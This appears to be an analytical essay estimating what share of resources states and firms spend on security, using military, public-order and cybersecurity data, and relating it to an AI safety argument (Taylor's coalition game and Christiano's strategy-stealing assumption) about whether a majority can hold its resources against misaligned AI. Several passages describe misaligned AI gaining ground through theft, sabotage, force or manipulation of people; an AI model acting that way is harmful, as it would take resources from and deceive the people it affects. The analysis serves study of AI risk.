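# How Much of Their Resources Defenders Mobilize for Security in Peace and War

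## Defining the share to be estimated

The security share is the fraction of a defender's resources that goes to protection in a given period. A defender is any state, organisation or group that holds resources and faces a threat to them. In peacetime, most countries spend a few percent of their output on armed forces, while in the largest wars states have spent 40 to 70 percent. The security share is also of interest to AI safety researchers, some of whom consider a future in which people and well-behaved AI systems hold nearly all resources and misaligned AI systems hold the rest. Misaligned systems are those that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.

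The majority may not come out ahead in that future, because resources count in a contest only if their holders commit them. Suppose one side holds 99 units and the other holds 1. If the small side commits everything and the large side commits 1 percent, the large side's effort is 0.99 against the small side's 1, so the large side is slightly weaker. In general, the ratio of efforts equals the ratio of resources multiplied by the ratio of shares committed, so a side can lose a large lead in resources by committing only a small share of them.

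The war in Ukraine is a milder case. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that Russia spent $190 billion on its military in 2025, or 7.5 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). Ukraine spent $84.1 billion, or 40 percent. These figures imply GDPs of about $2,530 billion and $210 billion, a ratio of 12 to 1, but Russia spent only 2.3 times as much as Ukraine. If Russia had spent 3.3 percent of its GDP, a little above the American figure for that year, it would have spent no more than Ukraine. Two facts complicate the comparison. Ukraine's partners sent another $52.2 billion to support its state budget, and Russia, the richer side, is the attacker, although the arithmetic is the same whichever side started the war.

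### The four numbers

The estimate needs the ordinary security share, which is what the defender spends when there is no emergency, and the peak share, which is the highest it reaches during a conflict. It also needs the build-up lag, the time from the first warning of a threat to defensive effort at full scale. The last number is easy to forget: the part of the effort that bears on the threat in question. Together they give the useful effort at any moment:

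useful effort = resources × security share at that moment × part that bears on the threat

The security share in this formula starts at the ordinary value and rises toward the peak over the lag. A defender with a peak share of 50 percent and a lag of three years will therefore still be much closer to its ordinary share during a six-month crisis. The peak shares that people remember from history may hardly matter for a fast threat.

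The last factor can be well below one. The United States allocated $9.9 billion in 2025 to its Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear weapons. This counts as military spending, but very little of it would help anyone find a misaligned AI system on a rented server. With 99 units of resources and a share of 2.5 percent (the world average for military spending in 2025), a defender commits about 2.5 units. If half of that bears on the threat, 1.2 units remain, which is still more than an adversary with 1 unit can commit. If a quarter does, 0.6 units remain, which is less than the adversary can commit.

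Official definitions do not settle how large the relevant part is. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* describes military expenditure as an input measure with no direct relation to outputs such as capability or security. Its definition includes military pensions and peacekeeping costs but excludes civil defence, which protects people quite directly. The published figure can therefore be too high for one threat and too low for another.

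Governments also have reasons to stretch the category. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise their spending target to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, of which up to 1.5 percentage points may go to "defence- and security-related spending", which is loosely defined. Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. SIPRI found that NATO's estimate of Canada's 2025 spending was $5.0 billion higher than SIPRI's, and NATO did not publish what the extra money covered. An estimator who accepts a headline share at face value assumes that all the spending it includes is relevant, which probably overstates the share.

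### Choosing the denominator

The choice of denominator can change an estimated share more than any dispute about the spending itself. For the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), the research firm IANS and its partner Artico Search surveyed 587 chief information security officers. The average security budget was 10.9 percent of spending on information technology (IT) and 0.69 percent of revenue. These percentages describe the same budgets but differ by a factor of about sixteen, so people can choose between them to argue that firms take security seriously or neglect it.

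A share can also change because its denominator does. Between 2024 and 2025, security's share of IT spending fell from 11.9 to 10.9 percent, even though security budgets grew by 4 percent on average. IT spending grew faster, in part because of investment in AI. Security's share of revenue stayed the same.

A state's military spending is usually measured as a share of either GDP or government spending. GDP represents what a society could in principle draw on with enough taxes, borrowing and compulsion, while government spending is closer to what a finance ministry could redirect in a given year. World military expenditure in 2025 was 2.5 percent of GDP and 6.9 percent of government spending. For Ukraine the figures were 40 and 63 percent. The share of GDP can overstate how much of its available resources a defender mobilizes, because foreign support adds to what a country can use without adding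 to its GDP. Adding the $52.2 billion of budget support to Ukraine's GDP lowers the military's share to about 32 percent, though this calculation is crude because much of the support came as loans.

For AI, the share could also be measured in compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. A developer could devote a tenth of its compute but a hundredth of its revenue to safety work, or the reverse, and both figures would be correct.

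The right denominator depends on the claim that the share is meant to support. If the claim assumes that the majority holds 99 percent of some resource, the security share has to be a share of that same resource. Compute is the natural denominator if the contest depends on who can run more copies of capable systems. If a misaligned AI would mostly hire people and buy goods, GDP or revenue fits better. It is easy to take the 99 percent from one resource and the security share from another, and this mistake can reverse the conclusion because two reasonable denominators can differ by a factor of sixteen.

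Estimators can convert a share of one denominator into a share of another if they know the ratio between the two. The two IANS figures imply that IT spending is around 6 percent of revenue, so a tenth of the IT budget is roughly 0.6 percent of revenue. Such a conversion gives little more than the order of magnitude, because dividing one average ratio by another does not give an exact result.

### Flows, stocks and prices

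GDP, revenue and military spending are flows, measured per year. A defender also has stocks, such as equipment, bases, trained people, hardened software and chips in data centres, which the yearly share of spending does not show. If a country with an output of 100 a year spends 2 a year on its armed forces, and 0.5 of that buys equipment that lasts twenty years, then after twenty years it owns equipment that cost 10. That is five times its annual military spending, and it can use much of that equipment on the first day of a war.

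Military aid accounts show the difference between existing stock and new spending. When a donor hands over tanks it already owns, SIPRI counts the cost of replacing them but not their estimated value. The recipient's strength can therefore jump in a year when no country's spending changes much. The 99 percent figure for AI could likewise refer to chips already installed or to chips that factories will make next year. The installed stock matters more in a short contest, while new production matters more over many years.

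Mixing current and constant prices causes a simpler error. Current prices are those of the year in question, while constant prices restate every year's spending in the money of one base year to remove inflation. Iran's military spending rose in current prices in 2025 but fell by 5.6 percent in constant prices, because inflation was 42 percent. This problem mostly disappears when spending is expressed as a share of GDP, which SIPRI calls the military burden. SIPRI divides spending by GDP for the same year, with both in current prices and local currency, so general inflation cancels out. It does not cancel out if someone divides spending in constant 2024 dollars by GDP in current dollars.

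Even when the division is right, SIPRI's figures have two limits. SIPRI adjusts for inflation with consumer prices to measure what a society gives up for its military, so the constant-price series does not measure how many shells the money buys. It also converts currencies at market exchange rates, which do not always reflect differences in price levels. The 2.3 to 1 ratio between Russia and Ukraine is in dollars, and the ratio of soldiers and weapons could be quite different.

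### The argument that a majority keeps its share

This matters for AI because of a result in game theory. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* describes a game in which each of n players picks an action and the rules then divide a fixed prize into nonnegative parts that add up to 1. The division may also depend on an unknown fact about the environment. The game is symmetric, so if the players trade places, their parts of the prize do too.

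Suppose one coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and everyone else forms a second coalition. Taylor proves that the large coalition, given the small one's policy, can get at least (k−1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. To do this, the majority forms k−1 groups, each the size of the minority, and each group chooses its actions independently using the minority's own policy. Any players left over can do anything. The rules treat these groups and the minority identically, so all k have the same expected share. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, the minority's expected share is at most 1/k. With k = 100, the minority can expect at most 1 percent of the prize.

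Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this argument to the real world, where it depends on a premise he named the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" if people can decide later how to use it. Christiano considers the assumption a plausible default and has listed eleven ways it could fail.

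Taylor acknowledges two problems with the copying in the proof. The majority has to know the minority's policy, and it is unclear what copying would mean in practice, because a good way to gain resources depends on one's position. Christiano answers that an aligned AI can run the same kind of search for good plans that the misaligned one ran, so nobody has to watch the other side and imitate it. That seems right about planning, but it doesn't show that anyone will act on the plans.

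In the proof, all 99 groups play the minority's policy with every player they have. Players in Taylor's game cannot put only part of their effort into the contest and spend the rest on other things, such as schools or holidays. If only m groups copy the minority and the others do something else, the same proof still works, but it gives a weaker bound, showing only that the minority can expect at most 1/(m+1).

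| Groups that compete, out of 99 | Share of the majority's resources | Most the minority can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 1% |
| 50 | 51% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 2% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |

These figures are upper limits, and the minority may get less in a particular game. In the upper rows, a majority that holds back half of its resources loses almost nothing, and one that holds back nine tenths still keeps at least 91 percent if the groups outside the contest lose nothing to anyone else. Losses can become serious when the majority mobilizes only a few percent of its resources, which is the range of peacetime military burdens.

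The security share is the right measure of "competing" if the misaligned AI gains ground through theft, sabotage or force. Ordinary business doesn't protect against these and may well be their target, so only protective effort counts. If the AI instead gains ground by earning money, every ordinary firm competes with it just by doing business, and the table understates the share of resources competing with it.

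Three of Christiano's exceptions concern effort and coordination. The most direct is that people care about many things besides long-run influence, while a misaligned AI might care about nothing else. Another, related exception is that people may refuse to make the sacrifices some defences require. If an AI system could manipulate anyone it talked to, people could protect themselves by cutting off contact except in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano doubts that they would accept this restriction.

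The remaining exception is that agents with simple goals may find it easier to act together than people who want many different things. This affects Taylor's proof less than one might expect, because the 99 groups don't have to coordinate with one another, and each only has to be as well organised internally as the minority. Coordination across groups matters more for getting more than 99 percent, for instance by agreeing to shut misaligned systems down. Taylor illustrates this with an artificial game in which the prize goes to whoever chose the most popular action, so a majority that picks one action at random and plays it together takes nearly everything.

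On effort, Christiano replies that one can count only the part of people's preferences that is about the long term, so a majority that cares less about the future enters the contest as a smaller majority. In Christiano's view, this may give misaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition goes from there. But the security share determines the size of that advantage. By the table's ceilings, a majority could lose about 8 of its 99 points if it commits a tenth of its resources, and about 49 if it commits a hundredth.

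## Measuring what countries spend on security in peacetime

Countries at peace fall between those two cases, a tenth and a hundredth, and are closer to the hundredth. By SIPRI's count, governments spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, the highest total it has recorded. That was 2.5 percent of world GDP. The United States spent 3.1 percent of its GDP, Germany 2.3 percent, China 1.7 percent and Japan 1.4 percent. These shares were unusually high for Germany, which had not passed 2 percent since 1990, and for Japan, which had not spent so large a share since 1958. Switzerland spent 0.8 percent and Mexico 0.7 percent.

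The world average includes countries at war, so it slightly overstates peacetime spending. Leaving out Russia, Ukraine and Israel lowers it to about 2.3 percent. The change is small because the three together produce only about 3 percent of world output.

The average also gives large economies more weight, and the United States alone accounts for a third of the spending. SIPRI's regional averages count every state equally, and by that measure the Americas average only 1.2 percent. The weighted average is more useful for estimating how much of its combined resources a majority spends, and the unweighted one for estimating how much a typical government does.

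### Changes since 1988

SIPRI's chart of world military spending starts in 1988. Spending fell after the Soviet Union collapsed, reaching a low of about $1.2 trillion in the mid-1990s, adjusted for inflation, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). It is now about 2.4 times as high. Spending in the Americas has been fairly flat since about 2010. Most of the later growth came from Asia, where China's economy was expanding quickly, and more recently from Europe.

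The blog's conclusion that the military's share of world GDP has fallen over those thirty years depends heavily on its assumption that the world economy grew by 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, output would have grown 2.8-fold and the share would have shrunk by about a seventh. At 3 percent, output would have grown 2.4-fold and the share would be unchanged. SIPRI's direct figures for recent years are more reliable. They put the share at 2.2 percent in 2016, 2.4 percent in 2024 and 2.5 percent in 2025, the highest since 2009.

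Military spending can also grow for decades without its share of GDP changing. China has raised its military spending 31 years in a row, and by 62 percent between 2016 and 2025, but the share is still 1.7 percent because its economy grew about as fast. The American share has fallen. It averaged 4.1 percent over fifty years, and the Congressional Budget Office projects 2.4 percent for 2036, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The United States Spends More on Defense Than the Next 6 Countries*.

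NATO (2026) reports that Canada and the alliance's European members together raised their defense spending from 1.4 percent of their combined output in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, to 2.3 percent in 2025. This is a large increase proportionally, but more than 97 percent of their output still went to other things.

### Why the counts disagree

The published share for the same country and year can differ by several tenths of a percentage point between sources. SIPRI's figure for American spending in 2025 is $954 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office's is $893 billion. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation attributes much of the difference to military pensions and some spending on international affairs, which SIPRI includes.

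The gap is wider for China. SIPRI's estimate is about 1.4 times the official defence budget because it adds the paramilitary People's Armed Police, part of the coast guard, and military research that other ministries fund. Counting only the official budget, China's military burden would be about 1.2 percent of GDP.

NATO's definition resembles SIPRI's. NATO counts what national governments pay for their armed forces, including pensions, research and stockpiles of finished equipment. It counts spending on police and coast guards only for the share of those forces that has military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad alongside the military. It leaves out civil defence.

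The two organisations' totals for the alliance are almost the same. In mid-2025 NATO (2025) expected its members to spend $1,588 billion that year, and SIPRI later estimated that they had spent $1,581 billion. The estimates for individual countries differ more. NATO estimated Canada's spending at 2.0 percent of GDP, while SIPRI estimated it at 1.6 percent.

Such gaps matter most near a threshold. In 2014 NATO's members agreed to aim for 2 percent of GDP, and NATO wrote in its annual report for 2025 that all of them had reported reaching it. NATO's data were later updated with actual spending in place of the governments' plans, and Czechia, Slovenia and Albania fell below 2 percent. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes this revision and notes that another 12 members had only just cleared 2 percent.

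Leaving aside Iceland, which has no armed forces, SIPRI's method puts eight members below 2 percent for the same year, and the defence intelligence company Janes counts eleven. Any of these sources is probably good enough for estimating a country's share to within half a percentage point, but they are much less reliable for deciding which countries have met a target.

### NATO's new target

NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) divides the members' 2035 spending target of 5 percent of GDP into two parts. At least 3.5 percent of GDP has to go to core defence, under NATO's existing definition, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians, and strengthening the arms industry. The members will review the plan in 2029. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports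 that Spain obtained an exemption.

The two parts of the target are hard to keep separate. SIPRI researchers point out that spending on the arms industry and defence infrastructure would typically count as core defence already, so the same money could fit under either part. Aid to Ukraine is also hard to classify. Under the declaration, members can count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence, but NATO's published definition excludes direct military aid and includes aid to partner countries only if it goes through approved trust funds.

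NATO's official figures don't cover progress towards the 1.5 percent target, so governments describe their own. Estonia's prime minister said in July 2026 that the country spends almost 7 percent of GDP on defence, including 5.4 percent on core defence. NATO estimated Estonia's core spending for the year at 5.1 percent.

Only the 3.5 percent part of the target is comparable with the world average of 2.5 percent, because the rest includes spending that SIPRI would not count. SIPRI researchers calculate that reaching 3.5 percent would bring NATO's military spending to about $2.9 trillion in 2035, roughly what the whole world spent in 2025. In 2024 only nine countries spent 5 percent or more of GDP on their militaries, and the countries that spent the largest shares were at war.

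### Adding police, courts, prisons and guards

Governments also spend money to protect people from one another. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on public order and safety* (2025) reports that European Union (EU) governments spent 1.7 percent of GDP on this in 2023. Police, including border and coast guards, accounted for 0.9 percent of GDP, courts for 0.3 percent, and prisons and fire services for 0.2 percent each. Total spending by country ranged from 0.8 percent of GDP in Ireland to 2.7 percent in Romania.

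Private security employs more people than the police but costs much less. Small Arms Survey (2011), drawing on data from 70 countries, estimated that private security companies employed between 19.5 and 25.5 million people worldwide. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the world spent $319 billion on physical security services in 2023, about 47 percent of it on guarding. Its figures imply that equipment added about $51 billion. World GDP was a little over $100 trillion, so guarding came to about 0.15 percent of GDP, and services and equipment together to about 0.35 percent.

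These layers give a rough total for the world, using the EU's public-order spending as a stand-in for everyone's.

| Layer | Narrow count, % of GDP | Wide count, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 2.3 (without the three countries at war) | 2.5 (all countries) |
| Public order | 1.1 (police and prisons) | 1.7 (also courts, fire services and other items) |
| Private security | 0.15 (guarding) | 0.35 (all services and equipment) |
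| Total | 3.55 | 4.55 |

Countries spend roughly 3.5 to 4.5 percent of GDP on security in peacetime. The public-order row is the weakest part of this estimate because it uses EU figures, and the EU may not be typical. If the narrow count used Ireland's public-order share and the wide count used Romania's, the range would be a little over 3 percent to about 5.5 percent.

Adding the rows counts some money twice, mainly for forces that are part police and part military. SIPRI includes paramilitary forces in military spending if they have military training and equipment, and a government's own accounts may list the same people under police. Governments also hire private guards, and that money appears in both public-order spending and the market figure. About 21 percent of the EU's public-order spending, or 0.36 percent of GDP, buys goods and services from outside suppliers. If a tenth of that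 went to security companies, the overlap would be less than 0.04 percent of GDP, which is too small to matter here.

The table also omits some security spending. SIPRI includes soldiers' pensions in military spending, but Eurostat records pensions under social protection, so police pensions are missing. Figures for the security services market exclude guards who work directly for the company they protect, and most cybersecurity spending is part of IT budgets.

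One way to avoid double-counting police and military spending is to take both figures from Eurostat, which assigns each payment to a single main purpose. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on defence* (2025) puts EU defence spending at 1.3 percent of GDP in 2023, so defence and public order together came to 3.0 percent.

This is cleaner, but Eurostat's defence figures can be much lower than NATO's. For Poland in 2023, Eurostat reports 2.1 percent of GDP and NATO reports 3.3 percent. Eurostat warns that the two are hard to compare because they treat pensions, some police spending and the timing of payments differently. Timing probably explains much of the Polish gap, because Poland had recently placed large orders for weapons, and NATO records spending when a government pays, while Eurostat records it when the goods are delivered.

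### Counting guards instead of money

A headcount gives a rough check on the spending total. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use the term "guard labor" for people whose work is to protect property and enforce claims to it. In *One nation under guard* (2014), they count 5.2 million such workers in the United States in 2011, including private guards, police, soldiers, prison and court officials, the military's civilian employees and people who make weapons. They made up 3.4 percent of the American labour force of about 154 million. That share is close to the spending total, though partly by luck, because the United States spends more of its GDP on its military than most countries do.

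Jayadev and Bowles's earlier estimate was much higher, at roughly a quarter of the American labour force, mainly because it also counted workplace supervisors. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) uses its own, similarly broad definition, counting occupations "devoted to labor extraction", meaning getting work out of employees. By this count, the share rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

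These wider figures are a poor measure of the security share, since a supervisor who checks timesheets does little to protect a company from an outside attacker. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people* points out that Bowles and Jayadev's international chart uses an occupational category that includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and that private guards are only about a third of it in the United States. Adding any of these workers to the spending total would also be a mistake, because that total already includes the wages of soldiers and police.

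### How much goes to any one threat

Around 4 percent of GDP has to cover every danger from burglary to nuclear war, and any single danger usually receives a tiny part of it. Between 2022 and 2025, the United States allocated an extra $127 billion to its defence department for support related to the war in Ukraine, the largest in Europe since 1945. The department had paid out $65.1 billion of this by the end of 2025, or about $16 billion a year. That is less than 2 percent of American military spending and about 0.06 percent of GDP.

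This understates the American effort against Russia, because troops and aircraft that the United States already had in Europe also deter an attack. Much security spending is flexible in this way. Soldiers can fill sandbags during a flood, and detectives can move from fraud to terrorism. The effort against a threat is therefore at least the spending dedicated to it and at most total security spending. For a familiar threat, it may be well above the dedicated spending. It is probably much closer to the dedicated spending when the threat is unfamiliar and calls for specialists and equipment that armies and police forces don't have.

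Pandemics are a well-documented example. In 2018 the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated that the world should expect to lose about $500 billion a year to influenza pandemics, or 0.6 percent of its income. Most of this is the value they placed on lives lost. The estimate is an average over many years, most of which have no pandemic, and rare, severe outbreaks cause most of the loss.

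In 2022, while COVID-19 was still spreading, the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide and that international funding would fall at least $10.5 billion short. If governments make the domestic contributions that the two organisations expected, total spending would be about $20 billion a year, which is about 0.02 percent of world GDP and one twenty-fifth of the expected loss.

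Preparedness can prevent only part of the damage, so spending less than the expected loss is not necessarily a mistake. But the full $31.1 billion would pay for itself if it reduced expected losses by a little over 6 percent, which seems easily achievable. About a third of that sum was still unfunded, even though governments had just been through a pandemic.

In the formula for useful effort, the share of security spending that addresses pandemics is thus about 0.5 percent, if only dedicated money counts. The earlier example with 99 units of resources assumed a half or a quarter. Using the military burden of 2.5 percent to estimate governments' pandemic preparation would overstate it by a factor of more than 100.

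## Measuring what organisations spend on cybersecurity

Governments publish their military budgets, but few companies publish what they spend to protect their computers and data. Estimates come mostly from surveys in which security chiefs report their own budgets. IANS and Artico Search have run such a survey every year since 2020.

| Year | Security as share of IT spending | Security as share of revenue | Average growth of security budgets | Respondents whose budget grew |
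|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.6% | 0.50% | – | – |
| 2021 | 9.9% | 0.49% | 16% | 65% |
| 2022 | 9.9% | 0.48% | 17% | 78% |
| 2023 | 11.6% | 0.63% | 6% | 63% |
| 2024 | 11.9% | 0.69% | 8% | 62% |
| 2025 | 10.9% | 0.69% | 4% | 47% |

Security took roughly a tenth of IT spending throughout, and always less than 1 percent of revenue. These levels are more reliable than the trend. Between 2022 and 2023, security's average share of revenue rose by nearly a third, although security budgets grew by only 6 percent. If the same companies had responded in both years, their revenue would have had to fall by about a fifth. It is more likely that the respondents changed, since IANS adds new ones to those it already knows. Changes of about a percentage point in security's share of IT spending may be equally unreliable as evidence of a trend.

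The fall in 2025 is easier to believe because IANS gives a cause. Its *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), based on data from 355 security chiefs at companies with revenue above $1 billion, reports that security is shrinking as a share of IT spending because much of the new money is going to AI and other infrastructure. Security budgets grew by 5 percent on average in 2026. Security's share would now be about 10.6 percent if IT spending grew by 8 percent, and a little under 10 percent if it grew by 15 percent.

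These averages count every company once, whatever its size, and small companies spend proportionally more. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports that spending in IANS's survey ranges from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. That is around 1 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue and 0.3 percent for one with $10 billion. Large companies earn most of the revenue, so the share of all corporate revenue that goes to security is probably closer to 0.3 percent than to 0.69 percent. The survey also excludes companies without a security chief, most of which presumably spend less than similar companies that have one.

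### Why the retail survey gives different shares

Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports the results of a survey by the Retail & Hospitality Information Sharing and Analysis Center (RH-ISAC), through which shops, hotels and restaurants exchange information about cyber threats. In 2025, security took 5.8 percent of respondents' IT spending and 0.75 percent of their revenue. Retailers therefore seem to spend about half as much as IANS's respondents as a share of IT spending, but slightly more as a share of revenue.

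Different definitions are unlikely to explain this, because IANS also helped produce the retail survey, according to Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*. But the respondents differ. RH-ISAC's are more than 200 security chiefs in retail and hospitality, while IANS's own sample is 42 percent finance and technology companies and only 6 percent retail and hospitality. Banks and software companies have more that a thief can steal online, and regulators ask banks about their security, so it isn't surprising that these companies spend a larger share of their IT budgets on security.

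The higher share of revenue is harder to explain. RH-ISAC's respondents spent 3.9 percent of revenue on IT. Multiplying that by security's 5.8 percent share of IT spending gives 0.23 percent of revenue, less than a third of the published 0.75 percent. All three averages can still be correct, because a few companies can strongly affect the average of a ratio. Suppose nine of ten retailers spend 2 percent of revenue on IT and 2.7 percent of that on security, while the tenth spends 21 percent of revenue on IT and 34 percent of that on security. The averages are then 3.9 percent of revenue for IT, 5.8 percent for security's share of IT spending and 0.76 percent for security's share of revenue, almost exactly the published figures.

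A retailer that spends a fifth of its revenue on IT would be very unusual, though. A more ordinary explanation is that different people answered different questions. IANS lets respondents to its own survey skip any question they lack the data for, and the retail survey may well do the same. Either way, 0.23 percent could be closer than 0.75 percent to what a typical retailer spends.

Someone who needs one number for a particular company should start from its industry and size and take the share from a survey that measured it directly.

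### Converting the world total to a share of GDP

Market forecasts add up money, so they avoid the problem of averaging ratios. In July 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that the world would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026, after $213 billion in 2025. Its September 2026 forecast puts the 2026 total at $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. SIPRI's military figures imply a world GDP of about $115 trillion in 2025, so $120 trillion is a reasonable guess for 2026. Gartner's total is about 0.2 percent of that, roughly a twelfth of the share of GDP that the world spends on its militaries.

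Perini and Soltysik (2026), of the rival research firm IDC, forecast a higher total of $308 billion, or 0.26 percent of world GDP, in *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026*. They expect the United States to account for almost half of it, $150 billion. That is a little under 0.5 percent of American GDP, while the rest of the world spends about 0.18 percent of its GDP.

Both totals probably leave out the pay of organisations' own security staff, which is a large cost, because they count only what organisations buy on the market. Staff pay made up 37 percent of the average security budget in IANS's 2026 survey. If the same were true worldwide, each total would cover only 63 percent of the full cost. The full cost would then be around $390 billion based on Gartner's total or about $490 billion based on IDC's, which is 0.3 to 0.4 percent of world GDP, although American pay may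 be a poor guide to pay elsewhere.

Adding cybersecurity spending to the 3.5 to 4.5 percent of GDP that countries spend on armed forces, public order and guards would raise the total by about a tenth at most. That total already includes some of it, because central governments are among the biggest buyers of cybersecurity and armies pay for theirs out of military budgets.

### Budgets since AI made attacks cheaper

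AI has made it cheaper to run attacks and to find software flaws, leaving defenders with a growing backlog of flaws to fix. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders. In the survey, 89 percent said their organisation had experienced AI-enabled attacks, and 35 percent said at least one had significantly affected operations or finances.

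IANS found that the average increase in security budgets rose only from 4 percent in 2025 to 5 percent in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, adds that the median increase was zero, because 45 percent of respondents had flat budgets and another 10 percent had cuts. A fast-growing minority of companies accounted for most of the average increase. Budgets grew by 14 percent at venture-backed companies, but by 1 percent at government bodies and nonprofits.

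Other sources show much faster growth. IDC expected the market to grow by 11.8 percent in 2026, and BCG's respondents reported or expected increases of 7 to 12 percent, depending on the year. BCG's survey is global, whereas IANS's respondents are mostly American, which may explain part of the difference.

Another part of the gap between market growth and budget growth comes from companies shifting their spending toward software. Hinton reports that software's share of the average IANS budget rose from 29 to 35 percent in 2026, while the share for staff fell from 39 to 37 percent. Since the whole budget grew by 5 percent, spending on software rose by about 27 percent and spending on staff stayed flat. Half of the gain in software's share comes from a new category for AI tools, some of which respondents may previously have listed elsewhere. Without that category, software spending rose by about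 16 percent, close to the 14 percent that IDC forecast for security software. Vendors' sales can therefore grow at double-digit rates while their customers' security budgets grow much more slowly, so using market growth to measure the growth of effort would overestimate it.

Security chiefs seldom attribute changes in their budgets to attacks on others. Among those with growing budgets, 48 percent named higher business or operational risk, and only 3 percent named a major breach in their industry. Company-wide cost-cutting was the reason given by 78 percent of those with shrinking budgets. The year before, Nick Kakolowski, research director at IANS, had complained that companies treat security like any other business unit (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*).

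Companies may need more time to raise spending, since most set budgets once a year. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 64 percent of IANS's respondents expect an increase in 2027, compared with the 45 percent who got one in 2026. But those increases may not be approved, and nearly half of BCG's respondents expect AI to push up spending for only a year or two before growth returns to normal.

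Most of this money still goes to defending against familiar threats. AI tools for security work, such as software that sorts alerts, make up 3 percent of the average security budget in IANS's data. Spending to secure AI systems themselves is smaller. Gartner (2026) estimates it at $2.8 billion worldwide in 2026, up 83 percent from 2025, and expects $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 1.1 percent of Gartner's total for information security and 0.002 percent of world GDP. It covers tools for controlling how employees use AI, protecting AI applications and meeting regulations. It excludes what AI developers spend on safety research, and only part of it would help against a misaligned AI system.

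### How much a firm should spend

Whether these budgets are too small depends on what security spending achieves. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed the standard model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm faces a loss L if a breach happens. Without any spending the chance of a breach is v, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the chance to S(z,v), and the firm chooses z to maximise its net gain:

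net gain = [v − S(z,v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the chance of a breach, that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring it as close to zero as one likes. Under these assumptions, a firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

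One of their formulas for S is simple enough to solve by hand:

S(z,v) = v/(αz + 1)

Here α measures how well the spending works, and an outlay of 1/α halves the chance of a breach. An extra dollar reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)². Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives

best z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

For a firm with v = 0.5, L = $10 million and α = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. Then αvL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the best z is about $607,000, or 12 percent of the expected loss of $5 million. Spending this amount reduces the chance of a breach from 50 to 7 percent and the expected loss to about $707,000. Each additional dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

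The same formula shows why a flat budget doesn't prove neglect. If AI helped attackers and raised v to 0.8, the best z would rise to about $794,000. If AI instead made defence twice as effective by doubling α, the best z would fall to $450,000, and the chance of a breach would be only 5 percent. AI is probably doing both, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

As defence becomes less effective, the best level of spending, z, first rises and then falls. It is about $1.24 million when α is a tenth of its original value, because the firm has to buy more protection to make up for its weaker effect. It is zero when α is a fiftieth of its original value, because even the first dollar spent would reduce expected losses by less than a dollar. A low security share can therefore mean that the threat is small, that protection is cheap, or that no available protection is worth its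 price.

Spending also rises more slowly than the loss. If L is $1 billion instead of $10 million, and everything else stays the same, the best z is about $7 million. The loss is a hundred times larger, but spending is only between eleven and twelve times larger, so it falls from 12 percent of the expected loss to 1.4 percent.

### The 37 percent limit and its exceptions

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that for two classes of breach function, the best z is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent, where e is about 2.718. The first class, which includes the formula in the example, is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1. The second is S = v^(αz + 1).

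For the first class, the exact ceiling is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1). That is 25 percent for β = 1 and 30 percent for β = 2, and it approaches 37 percent as β grows. The second class can reach 37 percent.

Yuliy Baryshnikov showed in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012) that the ceiling holds more widely, for any breach function that is log-convex in z. In plain terms, each extra dollar must remove no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A short argument shows why this is enough:

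1. Write S as v·e^(−f), where f starts at zero and rises with spending.
2. At the best z, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so f′·e^(−f)·vL = 1, where f′ is the rate at which f is rising.
3. Log-convexity means that f rises ever more slowly, so f′ is at most its average rate so far, f/z.
4. Putting this into the second step gives z ≤ f·e^(−f)·vL.
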